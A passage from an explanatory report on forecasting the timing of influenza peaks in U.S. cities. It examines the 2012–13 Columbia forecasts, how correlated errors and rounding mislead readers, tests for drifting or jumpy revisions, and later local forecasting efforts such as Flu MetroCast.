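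Chicago's forecasts had a large b. The runs differed in their starting values, parameters and start dates, but all used the same equations for a single strain, the same ILI+ series and the same scaling factor. With a factor of 5, all of them ran out of susceptible people too early. As the filter drew the runs together, the reported confidence rose from 35–80% on November 30 to 55–95% on December 14 and 90–99% on January 11, but the predicted peak was still three weeks too early.

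The look-up table should guard against this, because past success rates include the shared errors of past winters. This works only if the new winter's shared error is of the usual size. In the winter of 2012–13, more than half of the cities had larger scaled outbreaks than any in the seven test seasons. Chicago's record of dependable forecasts made the problem worse.

Shaman and colleagues also ran a version of the model without humidity. On January 4 they reported that it put Chicago's peak in week 49 or 50, with a confidence of 55–99%. This agreed with the version that included humidity, but both depended on the same ILI+ data and the same factor, so their agreement offered little protection against a shared fault. By then, the highest observed ILI+ so far was in week 52, which was evidence against both forecasts.

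One remedy is to vary the doubtful setting across runs. Yang, Cowling and colleagues gave each run its own scaling factor, initially between 1 and 10, and let the filter adjust it, so the spread included uncertainty about the factor. This could have made a large difference in the 2012–13 season. In the January 11 forecast for Miami, lowering the factor from 5 to 1 moved the predicted peak by at least six weeks. The reported confidence at a factor of 5 was still 65–99%, because every run in an ensemble used the same factor. This remedy does not account for errors that forecasters don't suspect.

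### Why 108 cities are not 108 tests

The 2012–13 evaluation covered 226,800 ensemble forecasts (14 weekly forecasts of 150 ensembles for each of 108 cities), all for the same winter. The cities had the same mix of strains and the same news coverage, and their ILI estimates came from the same Google method. Cities in the same census division also shared one figure for the percentage of tests that were positive, so an error in that figure affected all of them. According to Shaman, 84% of the cities peaked in week 2 or later, so a shared error that made the forecasts too early in one city tended to make them too early in many.

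A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the successes of any two cities have a correlation of ρ, then n cities are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With a correlation of 0.1, the 108 cities count as about nine tests, and with 0.3 as about three. These correlations are only illustrations, but neither is extreme for cities in the same epidemic. A success rate of 50% from 108 independent tests has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. From nine tests it is about 17 points, so the match at leads of four to six weeks would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 20% to 80%. The ranking of national calibration above city calibration comes from the same winter and is just as uncertain.

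Weather forecasters can check a probability of rain every day, but influenza forecasters see only one peak a year in each city, and forecasts made in successive weeks all predict that same peak. Shaman and Kandula expect that checking the probabilities properly will take decades of forecasts.

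## How can tracking be told apart from noise?

A predicted peak week can move between two Fridays because the new week of data changes the model runs, CDC has corrected older data, the random starting values differ, or the forecaster has rounded a spread of possible weeks to a single one. Only the first two reflect new information about the epidemic, but either of the others can move the published week as far as a real change in the outbreak can.

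### What moves the published week

Rounding has the largest effect when the runs split almost evenly between two weeks. Suppose 51% of an ensemble's runs peak in week 50 and 49% in week 51, and a week later the split is 49% to 51%. The published week moves from 50 to 51, but the average peak week of the runs moves only about three hours, from 50.49 to 50.51. Rounding can also hide a real change. If the split instead goes from 51–49 to 95–5, the published week stays at 50, although the average has moved three days earlier and the forecast has become far more certain.

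In the five bulletins from December 14, 2012 to January 11, 2013, all with a scaling factor of 5, the predicted peak for Memphis went from week 50 to 51, back to 50, to 51 again and then to 50–51. The prediction for St. Louis went from 50–51 to 51, 50, 51 and back to 50–51. On December 21, Shaman and colleagues explained that most of the Memphis predictions had been for week 50, with some for week 51, and that the split had since reversed. In both cities, the distribution of predictions had moved less than the published week.

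The dip on December 28 came from test results that CDC later corrected. With the corrected figures, both cities would have stayed at week 51 from December 21 to January 4. For St. Louis, all of these forecasts were too early anyway, because ILI+ there peaked in week 2, three weeks after the latest predicted peak week.

Shaman and colleagues ran 150 ensembles for each city on the same data, with different random values and start dates, so the differences among them show the effect of the starting conditions. In their published factor-2.5 results, between 39% and 52% of Cincinnati's ensembles were accurate on each date from January 11 to February 15. A forecaster with only one of these ensembles would have been right or wrong more or less by chance.

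If nearly all the ensembles move together, the starting values can't be the reason. All 150 ensembles for Providence, Rhode Island, were accurate on January 4, none were on January 11, and all were again on January 18. The data must have caused both changes. This could happen if the share of positive tests was too low when first reported. Data can therefore move a forecast away from the truth.

Two other changes can be mistaken for a response to new data. One is a switch from calendar weeks to leads, the number of weeks until the peak. For the second forecast of the season, Shaman and colleagues noted that St. Louis had jumped from four weeks before its peak to two, and argued that this could still be accurate tracking, given an error of one week either way. The predicted peak had moved only from week 51 to week 50, and the rest of the jump came from a week having passed. The other is a change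 of method. A reader who followed the factor-5 forecast for Los Angeles until January 4 and the factor-2.5 forecast on January 11 would have seen the predicted peak move from week 1 to week 3, mostly because the group had changed a setting.

### Are steady forecasts more accurate?

If noise makes forecasts fluctuate, a forecast that stays stable might deserve more trust. Shaman and Kandula tested this idea. They defined a forecast's streak as the number of consecutive weeks in which the predicted peak for a given place had not changed by more than one week. A long streak therefore means that several weeks of new data have not moved the predicted peak by more than a week at a time.

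The researchers made forecasts after the fact for 95 cities and 50 states over ten seasons, from 2003–04 to 2014–15, excluding the two affected by the 2009 pandemic. They combined four epidemic models with four filters and ran each of the 16 combinations five times to allow for the random starting values. With 20 weekly forecasts per season, this made about 2.3 million forecasts. They then added the streak to the look-up table of past forecasts, alongside lead and variance.

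Accuracy rose with the streak and fell with the variance. In the best groups, expected accuracy reached 85% for peaks predicted one to three weeks ahead and 62% for those predicted four to six weeks ahead. The averages are much less impressive. The table shows the method's mean expected accuracy for forecasts that turned out correct and for those that turned out incorrect.

| Probability assigned from | All forecasts: correct / incorrect | Gap (points) | Before the peak: correct / incorrect | Gap (points) |
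|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 63.3% / 33.2% | 30.2 | 33.5% / 24.9% | 8.6 |
| Streak | 62.7% / 33.7% | 29.0 | 30.5% / 26.1% | 4.5 |
| Variance and streak | 64.6% / 32.0% | 32.6 | 34.3% / 24.6% | 9.6 |

Before the peak, adding the streak widened the gap by one point. This increase is statistically significant, but with millions of forecasts almost any difference would be. Groups with an expected accuracy near 85% must have been uncommon before the peak, or the average for correct forecasts would have been higher.

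Over the whole season, the streak alone does nearly as well as the variance, but before the peak it does only half as well. This is probably because predictions stop moving once the outbreak is clearly in decline. A long streak at that point mostly shows that the peak has passed, which is already clear from the data.

The probabilities matched the observed success rates well, but Shaman and Kandula do not mention keeping seasons apart when they split the data, and a random split makes this test very easy to pass. Each forecast has 79 very similar forecasts for the same place and week, made from the same data with other models, filters or starting values. With a random split, about 71 of them would be among the 90% of forecasts used to build the table it is tested against.

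A random split also puts the same mix of winters on both sides. Suppose forecasts of a certain type were right 64% of the time in nine winters and 20% in the tenth. Both sides of the split would show a rate of about 60%, and the calibration would look accurate. But a forecaster in the tenth winter, calibrating on the first nine, would have published 64% and been right 20% of the time. Leaving out one whole season at a time would have been a fairer test.

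In the winter of 2012–13, the forecast for Chicago hardly moved and was wrong every week. Including this streak of nearly unchanged forecasts in the calibration would have made the group more confident in the wrong forecast.

The table shows Chicago and five other cities with a factor of 2.5, the version the group later published. Week 53 is week 1 of 2013.

| City | Nov 30 | Dec 7 | Dec 14 | Dec 21 | Dec 28 | Jan 4 | Jan 11 | Observed |
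|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 50–51 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 53 |
| New York | 52–54 | 52–54 | 52–53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Seattle | 52–53 | 52–53 | 54–55 | 54–55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 56 |
| Denver | 51–52 | 52–53 | 53 | 53–54 | 53–54 | 53–54 | 54 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 52–53 | 52–53 | 53–54 | 54 | 54–55 | 54–55 | 55 | 56 |
| San Francisco | 52 | 52–53 | 53–54 | 54 | 54–55 | 55 | 55–56 | 56 |

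The forecasts for New York and Chicago were about equally steady, but only New York's was right. On December 14, Seattle's forecast jumped to a peak two weeks later. That would have reset its streak, but it left the forecast one and a half weeks early instead of three and a half.

Steadier forecasts were more often accurate that winter. Among the 11 focus cities with an observed peak, seven had forecasts that never moved by more than a week at a time, and five of those were accurate on January 11. The other four had a bigger jump or a forecast split between separate weeks, and only Seattle's was accurate. Eleven cities in one winter are very weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Shaman and Kandula's.

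If a streak is defined by comparing each forecast only with the one before it, the predicted peak can drift far without breaking the streak. Under this definition, San Francisco had an unbroken streak while its predicted peak moved by three and a half weeks. Comparing each forecast with the first in the streak would prevent this.

Other models have produced forecasts that were both steady and right. *Forecasting Peaks of Seasonal Influenza Epidemics* describes forecasts for 2007–08 that settled five to six weeks before the actual peak, and by mid-January their average fell on the right week in February. Readers can tell such a forecast from Chicago's only by looking at the observations. On December 28, Shaman and colleagues reported that Chicago's ILI+ was much higher in week 51 than in week 50, even though a revision had just raised the week 50 figure by more than 12%, but the model put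 the peak in week 50. Readers could reasonably have distrusted the forecast from that day on, however long it had stayed the same.

### Forecasts that keep slipping

San Francisco's predicted peak moved later at all six updates. Los Angeles's moved later at four and did not change at two. On January 11, Shaman and colleagues noted that both cities' peaks were shifting by about half a week with each forecast. No single shift was large enough to worry about, but the repeated movement in the same direction was a warning sign.

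The economist William Nordhaus gave the reason in a 1987 paper on forecasts of all kinds. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. That information includes the forecaster's own earlier forecasts, so the next revision should not be predictable from past ones. Write F(t) for the expected peak week according to the forecast in week t, and r(t) = F(t) − F(t−1) for the latest revision. Then an efficient forecast satisfies

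E[r(t+1) | r(t), r(t−1), …] = 0

If a forecaster has moved the predicted peak half a week later on each of the last four Fridays, and can see that the next Friday will bring the same change, they should make it now.

Many forecasters fail this test. Nordhaus applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before them. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982. They found that forecasters responded slowly to shocks, which is consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes.

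A Kalman filter can also revise its forecast in the same direction week after week. When the model runs agree too closely, the filter gives each unexpected observation too little weight, and the rest of the correction arrives over the following weeks. If a forecast starts four weeks early and closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each update, it moves later by 0.8 weeks, then 0.6, then 0.5. A scaling factor that is too high can also cause drift, because the model repeatedly predicts that the outbreak will run out of susceptible people while ILI+ keeps rising. This could explain the drift in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where lower factors gave later peaks.

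If each revision is equally likely to go either way, two in a row will go the same way half the time, as Hewson (2017) pointed out to users of weather forecasts in *Forecast Jumpiness*. Six in a row will do so 1 time in 32. San Francisco's run is therefore unlikely to be luck, though a reader who searches 108 cities for such runs will find about three by chance. The Los Angeles forecasts add less evidence than they seem to, because the forecasts for both cities used the same regional test results.

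The drift indicated the direction of the error better than its size. On December 21, with data through week 50, the forecast peak for both cities was week 2. If the forecast peak had kept moving later by half a week per update, it would have coincided with the latest week of data in week 6. ILI+ peaked in week 4, so the original forecast was two weeks early and the extrapolation was two weeks late.

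An estimate can also drift away from the truth. Hickmann and colleagues estimated the week the 2013–14 season started and revised the estimate as data came in. After the peak, the estimate moved later and later, and its error grew. Their model could not keep ILI high for long after a peak, so the filter compensated by moving the estimated start later. Repeated shifts in one direction are a sign that something in the model or the data is wrong, and the forecaster has to find the cause before correcting for it.

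Nordhaus's rule applies to the average of the forecast distribution, but influenza forecasters usually publish the most probable week, which can move later predictably even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose that, as long as the peak hasn't come, there is a 25% chance that it will come next week. Next week is then always the most probable week, and three times in four that date will have to be moved a week later. The average of the distribution is four weeks away. It has a 75% chance of moving one week later and a 25% chance of moving three weeks earlier, so its expected change is zero. A reader should therefore check the average before concluding that a forecast is biased because its most probable week keeps moving later.

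A single outbreak provides few forecast revisions to test. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered pooling the test across several events to increase its power. For influenza, the events would be outbreaks in different cities and winters.

### How much should a probability move?

Nordhaus's test detects revisions whose direction is predictable. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a way to detect revisions that are too large or too small. It is based on the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should be learning, and so becoming more certain.

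Each forecast gives a probability p that the peak will come in weeks 51 to 53. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p from one forecast to the next. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero once the answer is known. If the forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from p to q, then

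(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. If the probabilities are correct, next week's probability q may be higher or lower than this week's probability p, but on average it equals p, so the right side averages zero.

Here are two forecasts that both start at 0.4 and come true. Their uncertainty falls from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to zero.

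| Path of the probability | Squared changes | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.4, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 1 | 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The erratic path has nearly three times the expected movement and the smooth one less than half. Neither path alone shows whether its forecaster is good or jumpy, because the two sides are equal only on average, over all the ways things could have turned out, including those in which the event does not happen. Suppose a forecaster says 0.4 and gets no new data before the outcome. The movement is 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. The average is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, which differs from the movement in either case.

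Under a simple bound in Augenblick and Rabin, a correct forecaster who starts at 0.4 could have a movement of 0.70 or more up to a third of the time. Under a sharper bound, rejecting a single path with 95% confidence takes a movement of about 2.6. That is equivalent to more than ten swings of 50 points, which a weekly influenza forecast could hardly make in one winter. There is no minimum movement for a correct forecaster. For example, the probability that influenza will not peak before New Year can correctly rise by a few points every quiet week in December and reach 1 with almost no movement.

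Comparing movement with learning becomes useful when there are many paths. Too much movement suggests overreaction or noise, and too little suggests underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than learning in the probabilities that more than 3,000 people gave for geopolitical events. Random error in the probabilities also creates excess movement. An error with a standard deviation of 5 points, independent from week to week, adds about 0.005 to the movement at each update, or 0.05 over ten updates, which is about a fifth of 0.24.

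They recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all the paths before relying on the average. At 0.24 per path, that requires at least 13 independent outbreaks. Thirteen cities in the same winter would not be enough because their outbreaks are not independent, which is also why 108 cities do not provide 108 independent tests.

The test also needs a probability for the same event every week. The confidences in the 2012–13 bulletins can't be used, because each one covers the peak week predicted in that bulletin and the weeks on either side. The event therefore changed when New York's prediction moved from week 51 to week 52. The probabilities CDC collects for every week of the season would work.

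When the individual model runs are available, it is easier to check the average peak week. The expected squared movement in the average should equal the expected fall in its variance. If the variance drops from 4 to 3 over a week, a shift of about one week is normal. If the average moves back and forth by a week every Friday while the variance stays at 4, the movement is noise.

### What weather forecasters do about jumps

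Weather services, which may issue a new forecast every 12 hours, call this problem jumpiness. Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger studied the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) in *Evaluation of the Consistency of ECMWF Ensemble Forecasts*. They found occasional large inconsistencies between successive runs, mostly seven to nine days ahead. They also warned that an apparent flip-flop in a single index can mislead, as in the Memphis case.

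*Forecast inconsistencies* uses an index that divides the distance between two successive forecasts by their average standard deviation. The same index works for forecasts of the peak week. If the peak weeks across each forecast's runs have a standard deviation of half a week, a one-week shift scores 2 and needs an explanation. If the standard deviation is three weeks, the same shift scores 0.33 and is ordinary.

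ECMWF advises forecasters to treat the latest run and recent ones as members of one larger ensemble, so that customers do not get sudden changes. Blending runs this way makes sense when the forecast shifts back and forth, but does harm when the shifts all go one way. Averaging this Friday's influenza forecast with last Friday's would have steadied the predictions for St. Louis and Memphis, but it would also have slowed those for San Francisco and Los Angeles, which were already moving too slowly.

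Changes between runs are less clearly useful for predicting the weather itself. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) report in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?* that earlier research had never shown such a benefit, though they question the usual practice of blending runs. For influenza before the peak, the streak added a single point, which is close to no improvement. In a thesis on tropical cyclone forecasts, Richardson treats consistency as a complement to measures of skill and spread, which seems the right role for the streak too.

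### Judging a one-week shift

In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). A one-week shift in a predicted peak is usually a weak signal, while an observation that contradicts the forecast is usually a strong one. The following steps are meant to keep the reaction in proportion to the signal, using the example of St. Louis on December 28, 2012, when the predicted peak moved from week 51 to week 50.

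1. **Compare the same thing.** Subtract calendar weeks, not leads, and check that the measure and the settings are unchanged. St. Louis passes, since both forecasts used ILI+ and a factor of 5.
2. **Undo the rounding.** Find the average peak week of the runs, or the probability of each week. If the average has moved by less than about half a week, treat the forecast as unchanged.
3. **Test the newest data.** Rerun last week's forecast with the corrected figures, then rerun this week's with the newest figure raised or lowered by a typical correction. The first figure for the share of positive tests in the division that includes St. Louis was 26%, and a week later it was 42%. A shift that depended on the 26% deserved no trust.
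4. **Change the random starting values.** Repeat the forecast a few times on the same data. If the repeats differ from one another by a week, a one-week shift between Fridays means nothing.
5. **Compare the shift with the spread.** Divide the change in the average by the standard deviation of the runs' peak weeks. A result well below 1 is routine. Around 2, look for the observation that caused it.
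6. **Look at the earlier shifts.** Four or more in a row in the same direction suggest bias, especially if cities with different data sources show the same drift. Check the scaling factor first. St. Louis was moving back and forth, so this step would have raised no alarm.
7. **Check the forecast against the observations, even if it has not moved.** If a later week is already higher than the predicted peak by more than a typical correction, the forecast is wrong. This step would have caught Chicago by the end of December. It would not have caught St. Louis, where ILI+ still seemed to have peaked in week 51 on January 4.
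8. **Ask whether the shift changes a decision.** A hospital that has kept beds free from week 50 to week 52 can ignore a move from week 51 to week 50 if the probability of a peak in those three weeks is about the same as before. If it has dropped from 70% to 40%, the hospital should reconsider, even if the predicted week is still 51.

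## Does forecasting city by city add information?

Separate forecasts for 108 cities are worth making only if they capture differences between the cities. In 2012–13, ILI+ in the 33 major cities that Shaman and colleagues listed peaked between week 50, in Birmingham, Alabama, and week 4, in Los Angeles, Seattle and five other western cities.

To test whether the forecasts captured such differences, the group scored each city's forecast against the observed peak of a randomly chosen different city, and repeated this many times. If the forecast peak week had been the same for every city, swapping the outcomes would have made no difference on average. The forecasts scored better against their own cities' peaks, and the difference was statistically significant from December 21, with data through week 50.

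Atlanta, New York and Seattle illustrate the test. On January 11, with a scaling factor of 2.5, their forecast peaks were weeks 51, 1 and 3, respectively. ILI+ peaked in weeks 52, 1 and 4, so all three forecasts were accurate within one week. When each forecast is compared with the other two cities' peaks instead, only one of the six pairs is accurate, New York's forecast with Atlanta's peak. Chicago's forecast that day, week 51, was wrong for Chicago but would have been accurate for Atlanta.

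A forecaster could pass this test by knowing only which region each city is in. The five Pacific coast cities on the list all peaked in week 4, and the five in the Great Lakes states peaked in week 1 or 2, so one date for each region would have been accurate for all ten. A stricter test would swap outcomes only between cities in the same region. The South Atlantic division would have suited this test because Atlanta and Charlotte peaked in week 52, Washington and Miami in week 2, and Baltimore and Orlando in week 3. On January 4, the forecasts successfully distinguished Atlanta from Orlando. Nearly all of Atlanta's ensembles and all of Orlando's were accurate, although the two cities peaked three weeks apart and Orlando's peak was still to come. But only 22% of Miami's ensembles were accurate that day, and none of Baltimore's were.

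Naming week 3 as the peak for all 33 cities would have been accurate for 25 of them, or 76%, while the city forecasts of January 4 averaged 61% accuracy for the same cities. But nobody knew in advance that week 3 was the right choice, and naming week 52 everywhere would have been accurate for only seven cities. Getting the national date right therefore mattered more that winter than getting the differences between cities right.

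### Why agreement among cities is weak confirmation

If the forecasts for Cleveland and Cincinnati both move a week later on the same Friday, it is tempting to treat each as confirming the other. In 2012–13, that would usually have been a mistake, because cities in one census division shared a single figure for the share of tests positive, p. Only Google's estimate of ILI, G, was the city's own, so for two cities A and B in one division, p cancels out:

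ILI+ in A / ILI+ in B = (G_A × p) / (G_B × p) = G_A / G_B

An error in p therefore raised or lowered ILI+ in both cities by the same proportion. All the differences between the data for Cleveland and Cincinnati came from Google searches.

The search data had a shared error too, since Google's estimates peaked later than CDC's figures in nearly every region. This weakens the swapping test, because the group took both the forecasts and the observed peaks from the same search-based series. The test showed that the forecasts distinguished one city's Google curve from another's. If news coverage made people in some cities search more, the forecasts could pass the test without matching when people there fell ill.

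The group modeled each city separately, with no infections passing between cities, but used the same model and scaling factor for every forecast. Disagreement between neighboring cities can therefore be more informative than agreement. All of Providence's ensembles became inaccurate for one week in January while Boston's stayed accurate, although the two cities are in the same census division and peaked in the same week. A low initial figure for the share of positive tests cannot fully explain this difference. Either Google's estimate for Providence was inaccurate, or the Providence runs were closer to a tipping point.

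### Which cities are easier to predict?

Shaman and colleagues found that forecasts made more than two weeks before the observed peak were more accurate in cities with smaller populations, higher population densities or smaller areas. They called the analysis, which covered one winter, preliminary. Their model assumes that everyone in a city mixes evenly, which is probably closer to the truth in a small, compact city than in a large, spread-out one. They suggested that large cities might be easier to forecast if divided into smaller areas.

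The shape of the epidemic also differs with city size. Dalziel, Kissler and colleagues, in *Urbanization and humidity shape the intensity of influenza epidemics in U.S. cities*, used medical claims from 2002 to 2008 to follow ILI in 603 areas, each centered on a city. In smaller cities, the cases fell within a shorter part of the season. In larger ones, they were spread over more weeks, and these differences persisted from year to year. The researchers measured the concentration with an index they called epidemic intensity:

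ν = 1 / (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the year's cases that occurred in week i. Suppose a small city has 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of its cases in five successive weeks, and a large city has 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% over eight weeks. Their intensities are 0.68 and 0.51, before the rescaling to between 0 and 1 that Dalziel and colleagues applied. Only a large error in the data could move the small city's observed peak, but two weeks tie for the peak in the large city, so a small correction would decide between them.

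Dalziel and colleagues explained the difference with a transmission rate that has two parts:

β(t) = κ + s × e^(−ωq(t))

The second part grows as the air gets drier, since q is specific humidity. The first, κ, does not depend on the weather. It represents transmission between people who live, travel or work so close together that the virus hardly needs to survive in the air. A crowded city has a high κ, so influenza spreads there even in the humid weeks of autumn. By the time the air is driest, more residents are immune, and the outbreak grows more slowly. When the researchers fitted the model to each city, κ was higher in larger cities, and data on crowding predicted it better than population alone. When they assigned the fitted values of κ to the wrong cities, the simulated epidemics no longer matched the observed ones.

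The Columbia model has the same form, with R0min in place of κ. The group drew its starting values of R0min from the same range for every city and relied on the filter to estimate any differences. Starting crowded cities with higher values might improve early forecasts, made when the filter has had little data.

Both studies imply that smaller cities should be easier to forecast, but they conflict on density. Shaman and colleagues found denser cities easier to forecast, whereas crowding in Dalziel's model flattens the epidemic, which should make the peak harder to pick out. Dalziel and colleagues did not test forecasts of the peak week, so the conflict is unresolved.

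Small places are also at a disadvantage because they have few cases, which makes their counts noisy. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, scored the regularity of past epidemic curves from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a perfect wave. For hospital admissions, scores were higher in larger populations, both among California's counties and among the states, and the smallest places scored around 10%. For the share of emergency visits due to influenza, the relationship with population was not statistically significant in any season. A share partly corrects for the volume of reporting, so it may be the better measure for a small city. Scores also varied by season, with California's statewide score for influenza admissions at 41.6% in 2017–18 and 19.5% in 2021–22.

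### Boroughs, neighborhoods and counties

Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, forecast influenza in the city's five boroughs and in 42 neighborhoods of about 200,000 people each. They used emergency visits for ILI from 2008 to 2013, multiplied by the share of tests that were positive in the federal region that includes the city. The period had seven outbreaks, two of them waves of the 2009 pandemic.

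They made every forecast in two ways, using the same epidemic model and Kalman filter. In the isolated version, each place had its own outbreak and no contact with the others. In the network version, residents mixed across the city during weekday working hours and stayed in their own area at night and on weekends. The researchers estimated the flow between places i and j from their population densities, p, and the distance between them, d:

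flow between i and j ∝ pᵢ^τ₁ × pⱼ^τ₂ / dᵢⱼ^ρ

The filter estimated the three exponents during the season. A resident's risk of infection then depended on how common influenza was in each place people from their area visited. For most boroughs, the formula produced flows similar to census data, and using the census figures instead left accuracy about the same.

Yang and colleagues scored the onset (the first week ILI+ reached a given level), the duration above that level, and the total ILI+ over that time. They did not score the peak week, because in small areas several weeks can have nearly the same ILI+. The table shows the change in accuracy from using the network, in percentage points, for forecasts made from five weeks before to five weeks after the predicted event.

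| Outbreaks | Places | Onset | Duration | Total ILI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | Boroughs | +2.4 | −3.6 | −5.4 |
| Seasonal | Neighborhoods | +7.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 2009 pandemic | Boroughs | +0.9 (not significant) | +8.3 | +14 |
| 2009 pandemic | Neighborhoods | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.6 |

Across all seven outbreaks, the network slightly improved forecasts for the boroughs on every measure, though the gain for duration could be due to chance. The gains for duration and total came entirely from the pandemic. In an ordinary winter, the network helped only with the onset. That benefit was largest for neighborhoods, at 14 points for onsets predicted zero to five weeks ahead.

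Yang and colleagues reasoned that commuters matter most when they first bring influenza into an area, and that local transmission then sustains the outbreak. They also suspected that the network carried noise from one neighborhood's data into the forecasts for others. Smoothing the data over three or five weeks made the network forecasts more comparable to the isolated ones.

The boroughs' curves were so similar (average correlation 0.955) that separate borough forecasts could add little about timing. The neighborhoods differed more, and some peaked weeks apart. That difference was probably partly real and partly noise, since each neighborhood has few ILI visits.

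Linking places helped more in a study of counties. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) forecast influenza in ten clusters of nearby counties over three seasons, using data from rapid-test machines in clinics and hospitals (*Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*). They fitted their model to each cluster's total, to each county separately, and to all the counties at once with mixing between them. Adding up separate county forecasts gave better cluster forecasts than fitting the total, and the linked version generally did best. Fitting the total probably did worse because outbreaks that start at different times add up to a broad curve, which a model of a single outbreak can match only by assuming that influenza spreads more slowly than it does.

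Linking counties improved the forecasts even though the data gave little information about how strong the links were. The choice of data mattered more. Two weeks ahead, the best model typically gave the correct range a probability of about 24% when Turtle and colleagues forecast positive tests for influenza A, compared with 8% when they forecast the total number of specimens tested. For total specimens, a simple average of other seasons forecast better than the epidemic models at every lead from two to ten weeks.

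### Metropolitan forecasts since 2025

Public forecasts for individual metropolitan areas returned on a larger scale in the winter of 2025–26 with Flu MetroCast. epiENGAGE, a CDC-backed team at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, organizes the project. According to the team's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines*, it covered areas in 11 states, including Texas, Colorado and Massachusetts, as well as New York City and seven regions of North Carolina. Most areas are groups of counties that share hospitals.

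Each Wednesday from November 19 to May 20, modeling teams were to forecast the share of emergency visits due to influenza for the current week and the next three. For New York City, they forecast the share due to ILI instead, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. The organizers combined the teams' submissions into an ensemble. They also collected state forecasts to check whether the local forecasts added information.

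Each area's figure now comes from visits to its own emergency departments, whereas in 2012–13 it came from a regional test result multiplied by a search-based estimate. If the figures for two neighboring cities rise together, their agreement is therefore better evidence than it was then, although the same models still produce both forecasts.

Flu MetroCast has no peak-week target. A team that expected a peak in the last week of December could not submit a forecast for that week until December 3. Before then, the forecasts could show only that influenza was likely to keep rising.

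Most other American forecasts don't go below the state level. According to the *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026) from MADMC, a modeling center at the University of Minnesota, CDC's FluSight dashboard forecasts hospital admissions up to two weeks ahead for states and the nation. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* covers the same measure as Flu MetroCast, but by state. RespiLens, another dashboard in the guide, includes some metropolitan areas and shows peak timing.

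epiENGAGE planned a pre-registered evaluation, after the season, of where local forecasts helped most. It does not appear to have published the results, or rules for a 2026–27 round, by early December 2026.

The best available substitute is a retrospective study, partly by researchers at the same two universities. In *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States*, Kim, Pasco and colleagues (2026) forecast the share of emergency visits due to influenza in 173 metropolitan areas in 31 states, for the 2022–23 to 2024–25 seasons. Using a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, they made one forecast for each area from local data and another from the state's data, then scored both against what happened locally.

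The weighted interval score in the table penalizes prediction intervals that are wide or miss the outcome. The last two columns show how often the 95% prediction interval contained the true value.

| Weeks ahead | Average cut in weighted interval score | Areas where the local score was better | Areas where the local point forecast was closer | Coverage, local | Coverage, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
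| 1 | 39.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 91% | 59% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 90.8% | 76.3% | 83% | 61% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 78% | 61% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 69.4% | 53.2% | 72% | 58% |

Local data helped a great deal for forecasts one week ahead and much less for forecasts four weeks ahead. At four weeks, the single-number forecast made from local data was closer to the truth in barely more than half of the areas. Both kinds of forecast were overconfident, and the local ones became more overconfident at longer horizons.

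Part of the gain came from comparing the city forecasts with state forecasts that had not been adjusted for each city's usual level. Suppose influenza accounts for 4% of emergency visits in a state and 6% in one of its cities, and both shares are about to rise by a tenth. A perfect state forecast of 4.4% misses the city's 6.6% by a third. But an official who knows that the city's share is usually 1.5 times the state's can multiply 4.4% by 1.5 to get 6.6%. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that officials might adjust state forecasts in this way, but did not test it. The adjustment would probably close much of the gap for forecasts one week ahead, when the current level matters most.

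The gains were largest in urban areas that make up a small share of their state's population, and in states with many metropolitan areas. Kim and colleagues projected the greatest benefit in California, Texas and parts of the Southeast. They left out areas with fewer than 250,000 people because the data there were too noisy, so the results do not extend to small towns, where White and León's warning about noisy counts matters most.

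Kim and colleagues compared when local and state peaks occurred, but did not forecast them. On average, local peaks came at about the same time as the state's, which favors using a state forecast where no local one exists. But some came more than five weeks earlier or later, and in 2023–24 the area around Des Moines peaked nine weeks before Iowa as a whole. A gap that long probably means the winter had two waves of similar size, the earlier slightly higher around Des Moines and the later slightly higher statewide. In that case, a hospital there that planned around a perfectly accurate forecast of Iowa's peak week would have been prepared for the second wave but not the first.

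## How well have the CDC's challenges predicted the peak week?

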